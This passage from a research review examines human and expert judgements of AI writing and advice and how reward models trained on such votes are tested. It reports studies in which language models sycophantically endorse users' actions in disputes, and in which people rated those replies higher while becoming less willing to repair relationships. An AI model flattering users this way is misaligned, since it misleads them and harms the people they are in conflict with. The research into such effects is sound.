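An earlier experiment on poetry used only untrained readers. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, showed 696 people ten poems, five by well-known poets and five that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in the style of other well-known poets. On a seven-point scale of overall quality, the machine's poems scored about one point higher on average, a difference of 0.67 standard deviations. All five scored higher than every human poem. Porter and Machery suggest that the machine's poems were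 easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence. In a companion experiment, 90% of the 1,634 participants read poetry a few times a year or less.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis responded with a paper titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). He and the participants could both be right, since someone who rarely reads poetry can enjoy a banal poem more than a great one. The experiment is weaker evidence about machine and human poetry in general, because it used only ten poems and a model that is now very old.

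### Shared target or shared schooling

The MFA readers may have agreed because they perceived a quality that other readers missed, or because they had learned the same preferences in similar classes, much as Stiennon and colleagues' raters learned the researchers' idea of a good summary. Their fellow participants wrote the human excerpts, so the MFA readers may also have favoured writing that resembled their own.

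The MFA readers may also have recognised which excerpts were AI-generated. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. MFA readers strongly avoided prompted excerpts with high detection scores, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. General readers were much less sensitive to such signs.

Fine-tuning removed most of these signs, and the MFA readers then preferred the machine's excerpts. Their agreement on quality also rose, to a kappa of 0.67, which implies that two readers made the same choice about 84% of the time. They chose the machine's excerpts 58% of the time, close to an even split, so they must have agreed on which human excerpts were better than the machine's and which were worse. Loyalty to fellow writers or suspicion of machines would not easily explain this agreement.

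Shared schooling could still explain why experts agree. Writing classes teach people to dislike clichés, and someone who has read less may be seeing a clichéd phrase for the first time. But other writers really have overused the phrase, and a reader has to know their work to notice. Training can therefore both create a taste and help readers notice more in a text.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) argues that literary quality depends on the reader. It uses 1,471 stories and the judgements of 101 critics, students and lay readers, all from five existing datasets. The researchers measured 17 features of each story, such as coherence and average sentence length, and estimated how much weight each reader gave them. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly non-experts, valued readability and rich language. The other, mostly experts but apparently including some non-experts, valued the development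 of themes, rhetorical variety and changes in sentiment. These results describe what readers value, but they can't show whether either group is mistaken.

A better test would use experts with different schooling. If critics from another literary tradition agreed with the MFA readers about the same excerpts, it would be more plausible that both groups were judging the same quality. Researchers could also check whether general readers agree with the experts more often after reading more of an author's work.

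*Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), which proposes a method for judging very short Spanish fiction, recommends using both groups, with general readers judging accessibility and emotional effect and experts judging a text against literary standards. This works if the developer keeps the two results separate. Averaging the 27% and 57% from the prompted excerpts would give 42%, which describes neither group.

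### The author's name

These comparisons hid the source of each text because readers' beliefs about the source can change their ratings. Porter and Machery told some participants that all the poems were by human poets and others that all were by AI. The AI label lowered the average score by 0.81 points, slightly less than actual AI authorship raised it. An experiment that showed the true labels could therefore have found almost no difference between human and AI poems, even though the text and the label each had a large effect.

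In Haverals and Martin's experiment with Queneau's styles, labels affected both the evaluators' verdicts and the reasons they gave. Evaluators praised a feature under one author's name and criticised the same feature under the other's. In further tests on language models, the preference for human work persisted even when the label credited "an award-winning AI". When 14 models judged one another's texts, a human label added 25.8 points on average.

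Labels have a similar effect on advice. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 801 people read an AI-generated reply to a personal dilemma, and the researchers told half of them that a person had written it. That half rated its quality 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale and trusted it more. The label made no significant difference to how far the advice changed people's views of the dilemma, even though anyone predicting this from the ratings would have expected a larger change with the human label.

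### What advice does to the people who like it

Some rating terms imply a way to check the rating. If an adviser is convincing, for example, people should change their minds after talking to her. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision with real consequences after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. They rated the chatbots as more convincing, rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, but their donations did not differ between the three conditions. The ratings of convincingness therefore did not correspond to any visible persuasion, though perhaps people have firm views about giving.

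Advice about a quarrel raises a further problem because it affects someone who never sees the answer. In a study of sycophancy published in *Science* in 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues measured both how people rated a model's replies and how the replies affected them, in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two experiments, participants imagined being someone whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. In the third, they talked to a model about a real conflict of their own. The table shows how sycophantic replies, which endorsed the person's actions, changed the average answers on seven-point scales.

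| Experiment | Quality of the reply | Belief that one was right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varied tone | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, varied author label | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Some participants also wrote a letter to the other person. Half of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest. Many participants described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair", so asking raters to reward objectivity might not have helped.

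In all three experiments, people gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to make peace. Whether that counts as harm depends on the criterion. For the imagined disputes, the criterion was the Reddit community's verdict, which reflects one group's norms. Nobody judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right and had less reason to apologise.

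The comparison also exaggerates the effect of agreement, because the other replies disapproved of the person's actions. Part of each gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version but found that readers often took neutral replies as agreement.

A rater who sees one answer can't easily detect this kind of sycophancy, because she knows only one side of the story and a reply that supports the user may be correct. The pattern appears over many cases: eleven leading models endorsed the user's actions in 51% of 2,000 disputes in which the Reddit community had found against the user. Raters never see that pattern in an ordinary preference judgement, which compares two replies to one prompt.

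Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral model and used a second step to remove validating language from its replies. In one experiment, 500 people each had short conversations about a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, without knowing which was which. When asked which model they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it often said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than those who chose another model to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

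These votes seem to be a valid measure of feeling understood. A developer who used them to measure how useful advice is would be adding a claim that the voters didn't make.

In another experiment, 1,364 people either had 12 conversations with one of the three models over three weeks or had no AI conversations. People who used the sycophantic model consistently found their conversations more helpful than people who used the neutral one did, and felt better afterwards. But they ended up slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70). They spent as much time with others as before, and their emotional well-being was no different. Ibrahim and colleagues had listed satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the difference needs replication.

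In a separate test, 1,099 people did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, after a single sycophantic conversation than after a neutral one. This somewhat supports the idea that criticism produced part of the gap in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, although the questions were different.

Ibrahim and colleagues also measured choice and long-term effects in different people. Their results show that the style most people choose leads to slightly worse outcomes on average, but not whether the people who choose it are the ones who do worse. To calculate criterion validity directly, researchers would have to record each person's vote and then track that person's outcomes.

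Whether people follow advice isn't a good substitute for such outcomes. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 British adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, or, in a control group, about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, but their well-being was no better than the control group's.

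However, participants whose model had access to their personal details followed its advice slightly more often than those with the impersonal version (77.7% compared with 73.6%) and reported higher well-being. Measuring later outcomes can therefore reveal differences between two kinds of advice, even if neither leads to better outcomes than a chat about gardening.

A month-long trial of AI companionship had a similar result. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a model that sought a relationship with its users made them feel about 2.5 percentage points more positive during conversations than a model that avoided one. The relationship-seeking model did not improve their mental health or social connections. Immediate ratings may capture real pleasure in each of these cases, but they give little reason to expect a lasting benefit.

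Developers would like a quicker test than waiting for outcomes. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study, evaluated two such tests, exam-style benchmarks and simulated users, and found that neither predicted where conversations with real people would fail. In the study, people who used chatbots for medical problems did no better than people who used more traditional tools, partly because the chatbots mixed good recommendations with poor ones.

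### Professional standards in counselling

Professions that give advice have written standards, which offer another criterion. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, worked with specialists in social work and psychiatry to define seven principles for replying to a client. Four cover basics such as empathy, relevance and avoiding harm. The other three ask whether the reply encourages clients to explore their own thoughts, supports their control over decisions and suits their readiness to change.

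These principles separate validating the client's feelings from prompting her to reflect, whereas a user's vote may combine the two. A good reply should do both, although the client may find the prompt to reflect less welcome. A sycophantic reply can validate her feelings very well without prompting her to reflect.

The researchers had various language models reply to about 26,000 client messages, then used GPT-4o rather than human voters to score each reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles. They averaged each reply's scores and kept only pairs of replies whose averages differed by at least one point. Two psychotherapists then judged 200 of the pairs. The therapists agreed with each other on 174 (87%). One agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 184, and the other on 170.

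With chance agreement at 50%, 87% agreement gives a kappa of 0.74, far above the figures for general preference data. The therapists' training is only one possible reason. The selection had already removed the close pairs, on which people disagree most. The therapists also judged each principle before giving an overall preference, which encouraged them to consider the same things. No ordinary raters judged the same pairs in the same way, so it is impossible to tell how much the training contributed.

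The agreement covers overall preferences on clear pairs, and it doesn't justify giving all seven principles equal weight. Zhang, Eack and Chen acknowledge that the weights should ideally vary with the case. Someone in danger may need safety far more than self-exploration. The study also didn't follow any clients, so it shows that the labels match professional opinion but not whether clients would benefit. Professional opinion may well be the best criterion available for a single reply, because therapy works over many sessions and researchers could hardly trace a client's recovery to one message.

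### Preferred and faithful summaries

A patient reader can check whether a summary is faithful, meaning that the source supports everything in it. Poems and most advice have no comparable criterion. A faithful summary can still be bad if it omits what readers need to know or is hard for them to understand.

Overall preference may give too little weight to faithfulness, since crowdworkers miss many errors in confident text. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026), researchers trained a model for factual consistency, but when GPT-4o mini compared summaries on overall quality, it preferred those from models trained on human-written references or human preferences. Its explanations suggested that the reason was their extra detail, which the consistent summaries left out because each added detail could be wrong.

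This is weak evidence about people because the judge was a language model. It also doesn't show that the judge was wrong. A summary can avoid errors by saying very little, and a reader may reasonably accept a small risk of error to get more information.

Human raters gave a different result in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026). Three crowdworkers ranked five summaries of each of 50 news articles. The summaries that scored best on average were those the researchers had selected from many candidates with the help of an automatic measure of factuality. Raters can therefore prefer more faithful summaries. The method may matter, since choosing the most accurate of several full summaries need not remove as much detail as training a model to be cautious. But 50 articles are too few to settle the question.

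How faithful a summary should be also depends on its purpose. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) examined human-written summaries meant to get people to read the rest of the article. The writers had added background knowledge that the article didn't contain. In a model's summary, the same additions would count as hallucinations, meaning unsupported statements. They may make a summary more interesting and do no harm if the reader goes on to the article, but an unsupported statement is much more serious for someone who reads only the summary. Raters who don't know which kind of reader the summary is for have to guess.

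Researchers can test whether a text is useful to a reader by asking her questions about what she has read. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) compared fixed, expert-written summaries of health research with ones that a language model adapted to each reader. Readers understood the adapted versions better and rated them more highly, so the ratings reflected a real benefit. But personalization could also increase the risk of hallucinations and of reinforcing what readers already believed. A vote based on clarity would therefore have been a poor measure of accuracy, even though it was a valid measure of understanding.

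Asking raters directly about accuracy doesn't remove this problem if they can't check it. In *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, 21 raters compared human and AI-generated titles for 50 medical papers and preferred the AI's 61.8% of the time. They also scored the titles for perceived accuracy, which may depend on a title's wording as much as on the paper.

### When the reader's preference is the criterion

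Some would say that it makes no sense to look for an outside criterion in matters of taste. On this view, people read poems for the experience, so if a reader prefers a simple rhyming poem written by a machine, an expert's opposite opinion is just another preference. A service that writes stories for general readers has no obvious reason to follow the preferences of 28 MFA writers.

The argument is strong when the reader has read the whole text, such as a poem, the developer wants to please that reader, and the result affects nobody else. She already has the relevant evidence, which is how the text affected her. Her choice could still be unreliable, which researchers would have to test by asking her again, but it could not be wrong in any other way.

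Using personal taste as the criterion supports less than developers may want, though, because it makes each reader the authority only on her own experience. A paid rater's vote then measures only that rater's taste. On the quality of the prompted excerpts, the general readers' kappa was 0.08, which means that two of them made the same choice only about 55% of the time. One reader's vote was therefore almost no guide to what another would enjoy.

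The argument also doesn't apply to every question about a creative text. Whether an excerpt resembles Han Kang's prose depends on her books, so a reader who enjoyed the excerpt can still be wrong about the resemblance. The general readers split almost evenly on the style of the prompted excerpts, while MFA readers chose the human version 71% of the time. The MFA readers have a better claim to be right here because they were judging resemblance, not saying which version they enjoyed more.

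The argument fails more often for advice. A person is the best judge of whether a conversation made her feel understood, and the 54.6% who chose the sycophantic model were entitled to want that. But she cannot know at the time whether the advice will work, and her preference doesn't reflect the view of the friend she doesn't apologise to. Similarly, someone who hasn't read an article can't tell whether a summary is faithful to it, though she can say whether she enjoyed the summary.

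Even in matters of pure taste, it can be unclear which of a reader's preferences should count. She may like a poem until she learns that a machine wrote it, or dislike a difficult one until the third reading. An expert has no special right to choose between these responses for her. Researchers could ask her again after she has had more time with the text or the advice. She would still be the judge, but she could correct her first impression.

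## Tests of reward models trained on these judgements

Developers usually test a reward model on votes kept out of its training data. The model scores both outputs in each pair, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the output the rater chose. A model may fall short of 100% because it predicts people badly or because people disagree, and accuracy alone doesn't show which.

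### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose 90% of raters would choose output A over output B, and the test records the vote of one rater picked at random. A model that sees only the two outputs can do no better than predict A, which will be right 90% of the time. If raters split 60/40, the best prediction is right 60% of the time. The highest accuracy a model can expect on the whole test is the average of these figures over all the pairs.

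Two raters agree less often than this. If a share p of raters prefers A, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The table shows a test in which raters split 90/10 on half the pairs and 60/40 on the other half.

| Pairs | Two raters agree | Ceiling against one rater's vote | Ceiling against the majority of three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split 90/10 | 82% | 90% | 97% |
| Split 60/40 | 52% | 60% | 65% |
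| Whole test | 67% | 75% | 81% |

A model that always predicts the majority's choice matches a single rater's vote 75% of the time, while a second rater matches it 67% of the time. The model doesn't need better judgement to score higher, because raters sometimes vote with the minority and the model always predicts the majority's choice. The same model's accuracy would rise to 81% if it were tested against the majority vote of three raters.

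The rate at which raters agree gives only a range for the ceiling. If two raters agree with probability a, the ceiling is at least a and at most (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. It equals the lower limit when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, and the upper limit when all pairs have the same split. Stiennon and colleagues found 73% agreement among researchers, which puts the ceiling between 73% and 84%.

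All this assumes that the model has no information about the rater. If a 60/40 split comes from two groups with fixed tastes, a model given each rater's group could predict every vote. But if the raters are identical and each picks A 60% of the time, no information about them would improve its predictions.

The human ceiling is hard to estimate from a few votes. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, has five designers judge each pair and reports a ceiling of 74.1%, the average share of the five who voted with the majority. But each designer's own vote helps decide the majority. If all five chose at random, the same calculation would give 69%, so 74.1% is weaker evidence of a shared standard than it appears.

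*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), which studies a different labelling task, avoids this by splitting each item's annotators into two groups. One group's labels determine the ceiling, and the other's test the model. If designers chose by tossing a coin, this method would correctly give about 50%. When a model still scores above the ceiling, the paper's rule is to suspect a bad estimate, leaked test labels or a mismatch in procedure before concluding that the model is superhuman.

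### Decisive scores on pairs that divide raters

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a model's two scores are. When raters disagree about a pair, a model could reasonably give the outputs similar scores. Zhang and colleagues used the individual votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to test whether reward models do this.

One of their models was trained to predict HelpSteer2's five-point helpfulness scores, averaged over raters. Its scores for the two outputs in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 points where raters agreed on a winner, 1.22 points on diverging pairs, and 0.86 points where most raters called a tie. On the most divisive pairs, where each output had a rater who significantly preferred it, the gap averaged 1.34 points, nearly as large as where raters agreed.

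They also tested whether a small gap could indicate that a pair is divisive. If it could, a randomly chosen pair with strongly diverging judgements would usually have a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. For every ordinary reward model they tested, including two large public ones, the diverging pair had the smaller gap only 40% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Training on every rater's vote instead of the majority's made the models less confident in general, but a small gap still didn't help identify divisive pairs.

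The definition of a diverging pair may partly explain this. It requires at least one rater to have more than a slight preference, which excludes most pairs of nearly identical outputs. When one answer is long and the other short, raters can disagree about which is better, and a reward model can score the two differently.

A reward model is also sometimes right to strongly favour one output in these pairs, because raters can diverge by chance even when there is a clear favourite. But chance can't explain all the divergence, because a model that Zhang and colleagues trained to predict a spread of rewards could detect it to some extent. Its warning of divergence worked 61.5% of the time on MultiPref. Its accuracy was 66.4%, against 66.3% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, so accuracy alone would not have shown the difference between them.

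Language models used as judges also tended to pick a winner when raters diverged. With a standard judging prompt, one judge picked a winner on 73.8% of MultiPref's diverging pairs, about as often as on its agreed pairs (73.1%), but on only 42.6% of the agreed ties. Where raters had diverged over whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge preferred the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. If a developer deliberately trained a model to refuse such requests, the model would get a lower score for doing so.

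### Infinity-Chat and the restricted range of ratings

Jiang and colleagues studied the same problem with 25 ratings for each response. They compared people's average ratings with scores from six leading reward models, four language model judges and 56 ordinary language models, whose scores measured how well they predicted the text. The correlations were substantially lower for responses of similar quality and for those people disagreed about most. The researchers suggest this is because models mostly train on clearly different responses that people agree about.

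However, a correlation also falls whenever the things being compared become more alike. Height predicts success at basketball quite well in the general population and much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall. If a filter reduces the spread of human ratings to a fraction u of what it was, and nothing else changes, a correlation of r becomes

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

To find responses of similar quality, Jiang and colleagues removed those with unusually high or low ratings. If ratings follow a normal distribution, their strictest filter removes about 18% of responses and reduces the standard deviation of the ratings by 31%. A correlation of 0.50 between the reward model's scores and the ratings would then fall to 0.37, even if the model judged the remaining responses as well as before.

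The responses with the most disagreement have the same problem, although nobody selected them for similar quality. An average rating can be close to 1 or 5 only if most people agree. If 25 people spread their ratings evenly over the five-point scale, the average is 3. The most divisive responses therefore have averages near the middle, and if this halves the spread of the averages, a correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.28. These averages also contain more chance error because the individual ratings vary more.

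The same reasoning applies to the pairs. A pair counts as highly contested when its votes are nearly even, so people's average preference is close to zero almost by definition.

A restricted range of ratings would lower the correlations for every kind of model, and they did fall for every kind. How much of the fall the restricted range explains depends on the spread of ratings in each subset. One could test this by drawing random subsets with the same spread as the contested ones and comparing the correlations, or by measuring the models' errors in rating points, which don't change merely because the range does.

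Jiang and colleagues worry that if people like two responses equally but a reward model scores one much higher, training will favour that one and make outputs more uniform. This worry doesn't depend on the correlations. The size of the score gaps, which Zhang and colleagues measured, is better evidence about it than a correlation.

### A benchmark for creative writing

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which tests whether models can judge writing when neither text contains obvious errors. It has 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, in eight genres from poetry and fiction to product manuals. Twenty language models wrote the texts. Eleven annotators with writing expertise trained for eight hours, then scored texts from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative and fit for publication.

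The benchmark tested four scalar reward models, which, like those described so far, return only a number. It also tested three reasoning reward models, which write an analysis before they decide.

| Reward model | Kind | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
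| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The scalar models averaged 52.7%, which the paper calls indistinguishable from chance. It concludes that reward models mainly learn to detect errors, and that judging subjective quality may require explicit reasoning.

The table doesn't support either conclusion very well. RM-Mistral scored 62.6% on 1,200 English pairs, far above what guessing could produce, which the average doesn't show. AceMath is a reward model for mathematics, so its failure on poetry is weak evidence about models meant for general use. In the January 2026 version, the English results for AceMath and Skywork-Gemma are identical in seven of the eight genres, which is almost certainly a copying error. At least one of those rows is probably wrong, which would make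 the scalar average wrong too.

The evidence that reasoning helps comes from one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The other two reasoning models reached 57% and 63% in English, no better than RM-Mistral, which doesn't reason. General-purpose language models didn't benefit from reasoning either. OpenAI's o3, set to reason at length, scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason first, scored 68.7%. The comparison doesn't show why RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B does well on this benchmark.

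Length is one possibility. The paper describes the texts in each pair as matched for length, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) repeats the description for 263 pairs it reuses. But the chosen English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. Some extremely long chosen texts raise the first average, and the medians are closer, at 962 and 792. Any claim about creativity needs a baseline showing how accurate a rule that always picks the longer text would be.

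The selection of pairs also affects what the benchmark measures. A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. The agreement rule is weak because, without ties, at least two of three annotators will always agree, even if all of them are guessing. The required gap is a better filter, but it favours pairs where chance errors widened the difference. A new panel's scores would probably differ by less, and its votes would provide a proper ceiling for reward model accuracy.

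Scores vary widely between genres, partly because the samples are small. On Chinese poetry, Skywork-Gemma scored 81.8% and AceMath 18.2%. Nearly all the percentages for this genre are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that there were about 11 pairs, of which Skywork-Gemma got nine right and AceMath two.

The results for English scripts are harder to dismiss because 13 of the 14 language model judges scored below 50%, which means they tended to prefer the texts that the annotators had rejected. This may be because the annotators' guidelines for scripts covered stage directions, sound effects and props, whereas the judges' prompt covered creativity, style and emotional resonance.

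WritingPreferenceBench tests how well a model matches the standard of one small, trained panel, but the reward models had learned from other people's votes on other kinds of text. Models that learn from the group they are tested on can do better. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) studied how annotators of safety data weigh conflicting principles, such as giving accurate medical information and avoiding alarm. Reward models fine-tuned on the annotators' choices could closely reproduce their priorities, while general-purpose language models differed from them considerably. A reward model that scores low on an unfamiliar panel's judgements may therefore still be able to learn subjective preferences.

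### Correct answers and everyday votes

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a widely used benchmark, deliberately avoids subjective preferences for the most part. In five of its six parts, which cover facts, maths, precise instructions, safety and staying on topic, a reward model has to give the highest score to the one acceptable answer among four. The sixth, called Ties, uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well on Ties if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and doesn't strongly favour one correct answer over another, such as red over green.

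Benchmark scores predict how well a reward model performs in some uses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 candidate answers in tasks such as maths, coding and general knowledge. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. The scores were less useful for predicting results in reinforcement learning. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good language models, and some of the top scorers produced worse ones because they came from a different base model than the language model being trained.

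In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' RewardBench 2 scores with their accuracy on everyday subjective votes from Arena. The votes were on creative and practical prompts that didn't require technical accuracy. Two annotators reread 50 of the answer pairs and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of them.

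| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Subjective Arena votes |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 68.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 66.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7% | 66.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 71.8% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT-RM-RB2 | 68.2% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 64.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 59.0% | 62.3% |

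The models are 25 points apart on RewardBench 2 and only 9 points apart on the Arena votes. The smaller gap doesn't show that skill at recognising correct answers hardly helps with subjective preferences, because the two scales are different. Guessing gets about 25% on most of RewardBench 2 and 50% on the votes. The models cover 45% to 79% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score on RewardBench 2. If the ceiling for the Arena votes is 75%, they cover 40% to 75% of the distance from guessing to that ceiling, which is almost the same range.

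The two columns also correlate at about 0.8 across the seven models, mostly because the three Skywork-Reward-V2 models lead on both. There is no clear relationship among the other four.

Jia and colleagues argue that the models have reached a limit, because none exceeds 70% accuracy and people agree with each other only 70% to 80% of the time. They may be right, but their data can't confirm it because each Arena pair has only one vote. If people agree 70% of the time, the ceiling on accuracy could be as high as 82%, and if they agree 80% of the time, it could be as high as 89%. Better models might therefore still score higher, and finding the limit would require more votes on the same pairs.

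They also trained models that receive a written criterion along with the two answers, such as a preference for concise replies. These models matched the original votes about 97% of the time. But GPT-4o had written the criteria after reading both answers, with one set justifying each answer as the winner. The test therefore shows that a model can match a description to an answer, but not that voters had those criteria in mind.

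Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, doubts that general-purpose benchmarks for reward models make much sense, because what counts as a good answer depends on the application and on the policies of the organisation behind it. He prefers measures of narrower qualities and notes that specialised models can still outperform general ones on these. On difficult translations from English into Chinese, a three-year-old model with 550 million parameters picked the better translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o.

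Gehrmann also had language models judge whether a source article supports a summary. Two reasoning models agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters. But both models matched the human labels less well than a model trained specifically for the task.

### Reward models trained on flipped labels

People often contradict themselves and one another, so it is useful to know how much error a reward model can tolerate. Wu tested this by swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in up to half of about 161,000 training pairs from the comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. He trained two sizes of reward model on the altered data and tested them on pairs with the original labels.

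| Training labels flipped | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points, to about chance |

The reward margin, or how much higher the chosen output scores than the rejected one on average, shrank much faster. Wu estimates that flipping 16% of labels halves the margin for the smaller model (86 million parameters), and flipping 33% halves it for the larger one (two billion).

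This pattern follows from the Bradley–Terry model. If a share p of raters prefers A and someone flips a random share s of the labels, the share that favours A becomes

p′ = ½ + (1 − 2s)(p − ½)

When 75% of raters prefer A, flipping 20% of the labels leaves 65% favouring A. A's lead in reward falls from 1.1 points to 0.6, but A is still the better prediction. Accuracy depends only on which output has the higher reward, so it barely changes until the share of flipped labels approaches 50%.

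Wu concludes that accuracy is a poor way to detect corrupted labels, and the experiment supports him. A model should become less confident when its labels are less reliable, and a developer can rescale the scores afterwards, so a smaller margin isn't necessarily a problem. It is more worrying that with 10% of labels flipped, the model changed its preferred output on 11% of test pairs, even though accuracy fell by less than a point. Two models trained on clean labels from different random starting points would also disagree on some pairs, so the flips account for only part of that 11%.

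The experiment resembles careless clicking and non-attitudes in which people choose at random, but not a presentation effect. If raters consistently favour confident errors, the wrong labels all push the reward model in the same direction, and it learns to reward those errors without losing any margin.

Wu also selected which 30% of labels to flip by the size of their margins. Flipping the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping those with the largest left it mostly intact. One would expect the opposite, because reversing a pair that 95% of raters agree on adds far more false information than reversing one that splits 55 to 45. The result needs replication before anyone uses it to decide which labels to check.

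With half the labels flipped, the data contain no information about preferences, but the model's scores still had a rank correlation of 0.39 with response length. Length therefore accounted for only about 15% of the variation in rank. The ordinary correlation was 0.15, about the same as for the model trained on clean labels. Some of a reward model's bias towards long answers can therefore come from the model itself, although people often assume that it learned this bias from raters.

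In a final test, Wu had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 candidate responses, then scored the picks with the clean reward model, which was trained on unflipped labels. The model trained on pure noise did no better than picking at random. Its own scores for its picks still rose as the number of candidates grew, because the maximum of 64 numbers is usually higher than the maximum of two. A rising reward is therefore no evidence of improvement. Because the judge was another reward model and not a person, the test shows only how far the corrupted models departed from the clean one, which may have faults of its own.

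Real labelling errors can be large and go unnoticed for a long time. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

### What each test can support

Even a reward model that reached the accuracy ceiling would only be a perfect predictor of votes. In the experiments on sycophancy, people gave higher ratings to replies that made them less willing to repair a relationship. A reward model that predicted those ratings perfectly would favour the same replies. Its accuracy would show that it had learned the ratings, but not whether the ratings measure good advice.

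| Test | Claim that it can support | Evidence that a stronger claim would need |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new votes | The model predicts the choices of this group of raters better than another model does | Several votes per pair, to estimate the ceiling |
| Score gaps on diverging pairs | The model's confidence does or doesn't reflect disagreement | Repeat judgements, to separate lasting tastes from error |
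| Correlation with average ratings | The model follows the general opinion across a wide range of quality | A comparison with the same spread of ratings |
| WritingPreferenceBench | The model ranks texts much as one trained panel did | A baseline for length and votes from a new panel |
| RewardBench 2 | The model recognises correct and acceptable answers | Votes or outcomes from the open-ended task itself |
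| Flipped labels | Training tolerates a certain amount of random error | Experiments with errors that all go in one direction |

Reporting accuracy separately for clear and close pairs, as *TASTE* recommends, would make the figures more useful. In the test where half the pairs split 90/10 and half split 60/40, a model that predicts the majority choice on every clear pair and guesses on the close ones scores 70%. A model that predicts the majority choice on every close pair but the minority choice on one clear pair in eight also scores 70%. The first model is better for a developer who wants to avoid plainly bad answers, but overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two.

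## Trials of other ways to collect and model judgements

Votes that record only a winner can't show why raters disagreed, so researchers have tried recording more than the winner and changing the question they ask raters. Which approach helps depends on the reason for the disagreement.

### Predicting how the votes will split

If raters have lasting tastes, a reward model should predict both which output will win and how they will divide. Zhang and colleagues, who compiled the ten causes of disagreement, built a model that predicts a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ for each output. A large σ means that raters will probably disagree about that output.

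The model treats each rater's reward for an output as a draw from a normal distribution. The difference between the rewards for A and B is then also normal, with

mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

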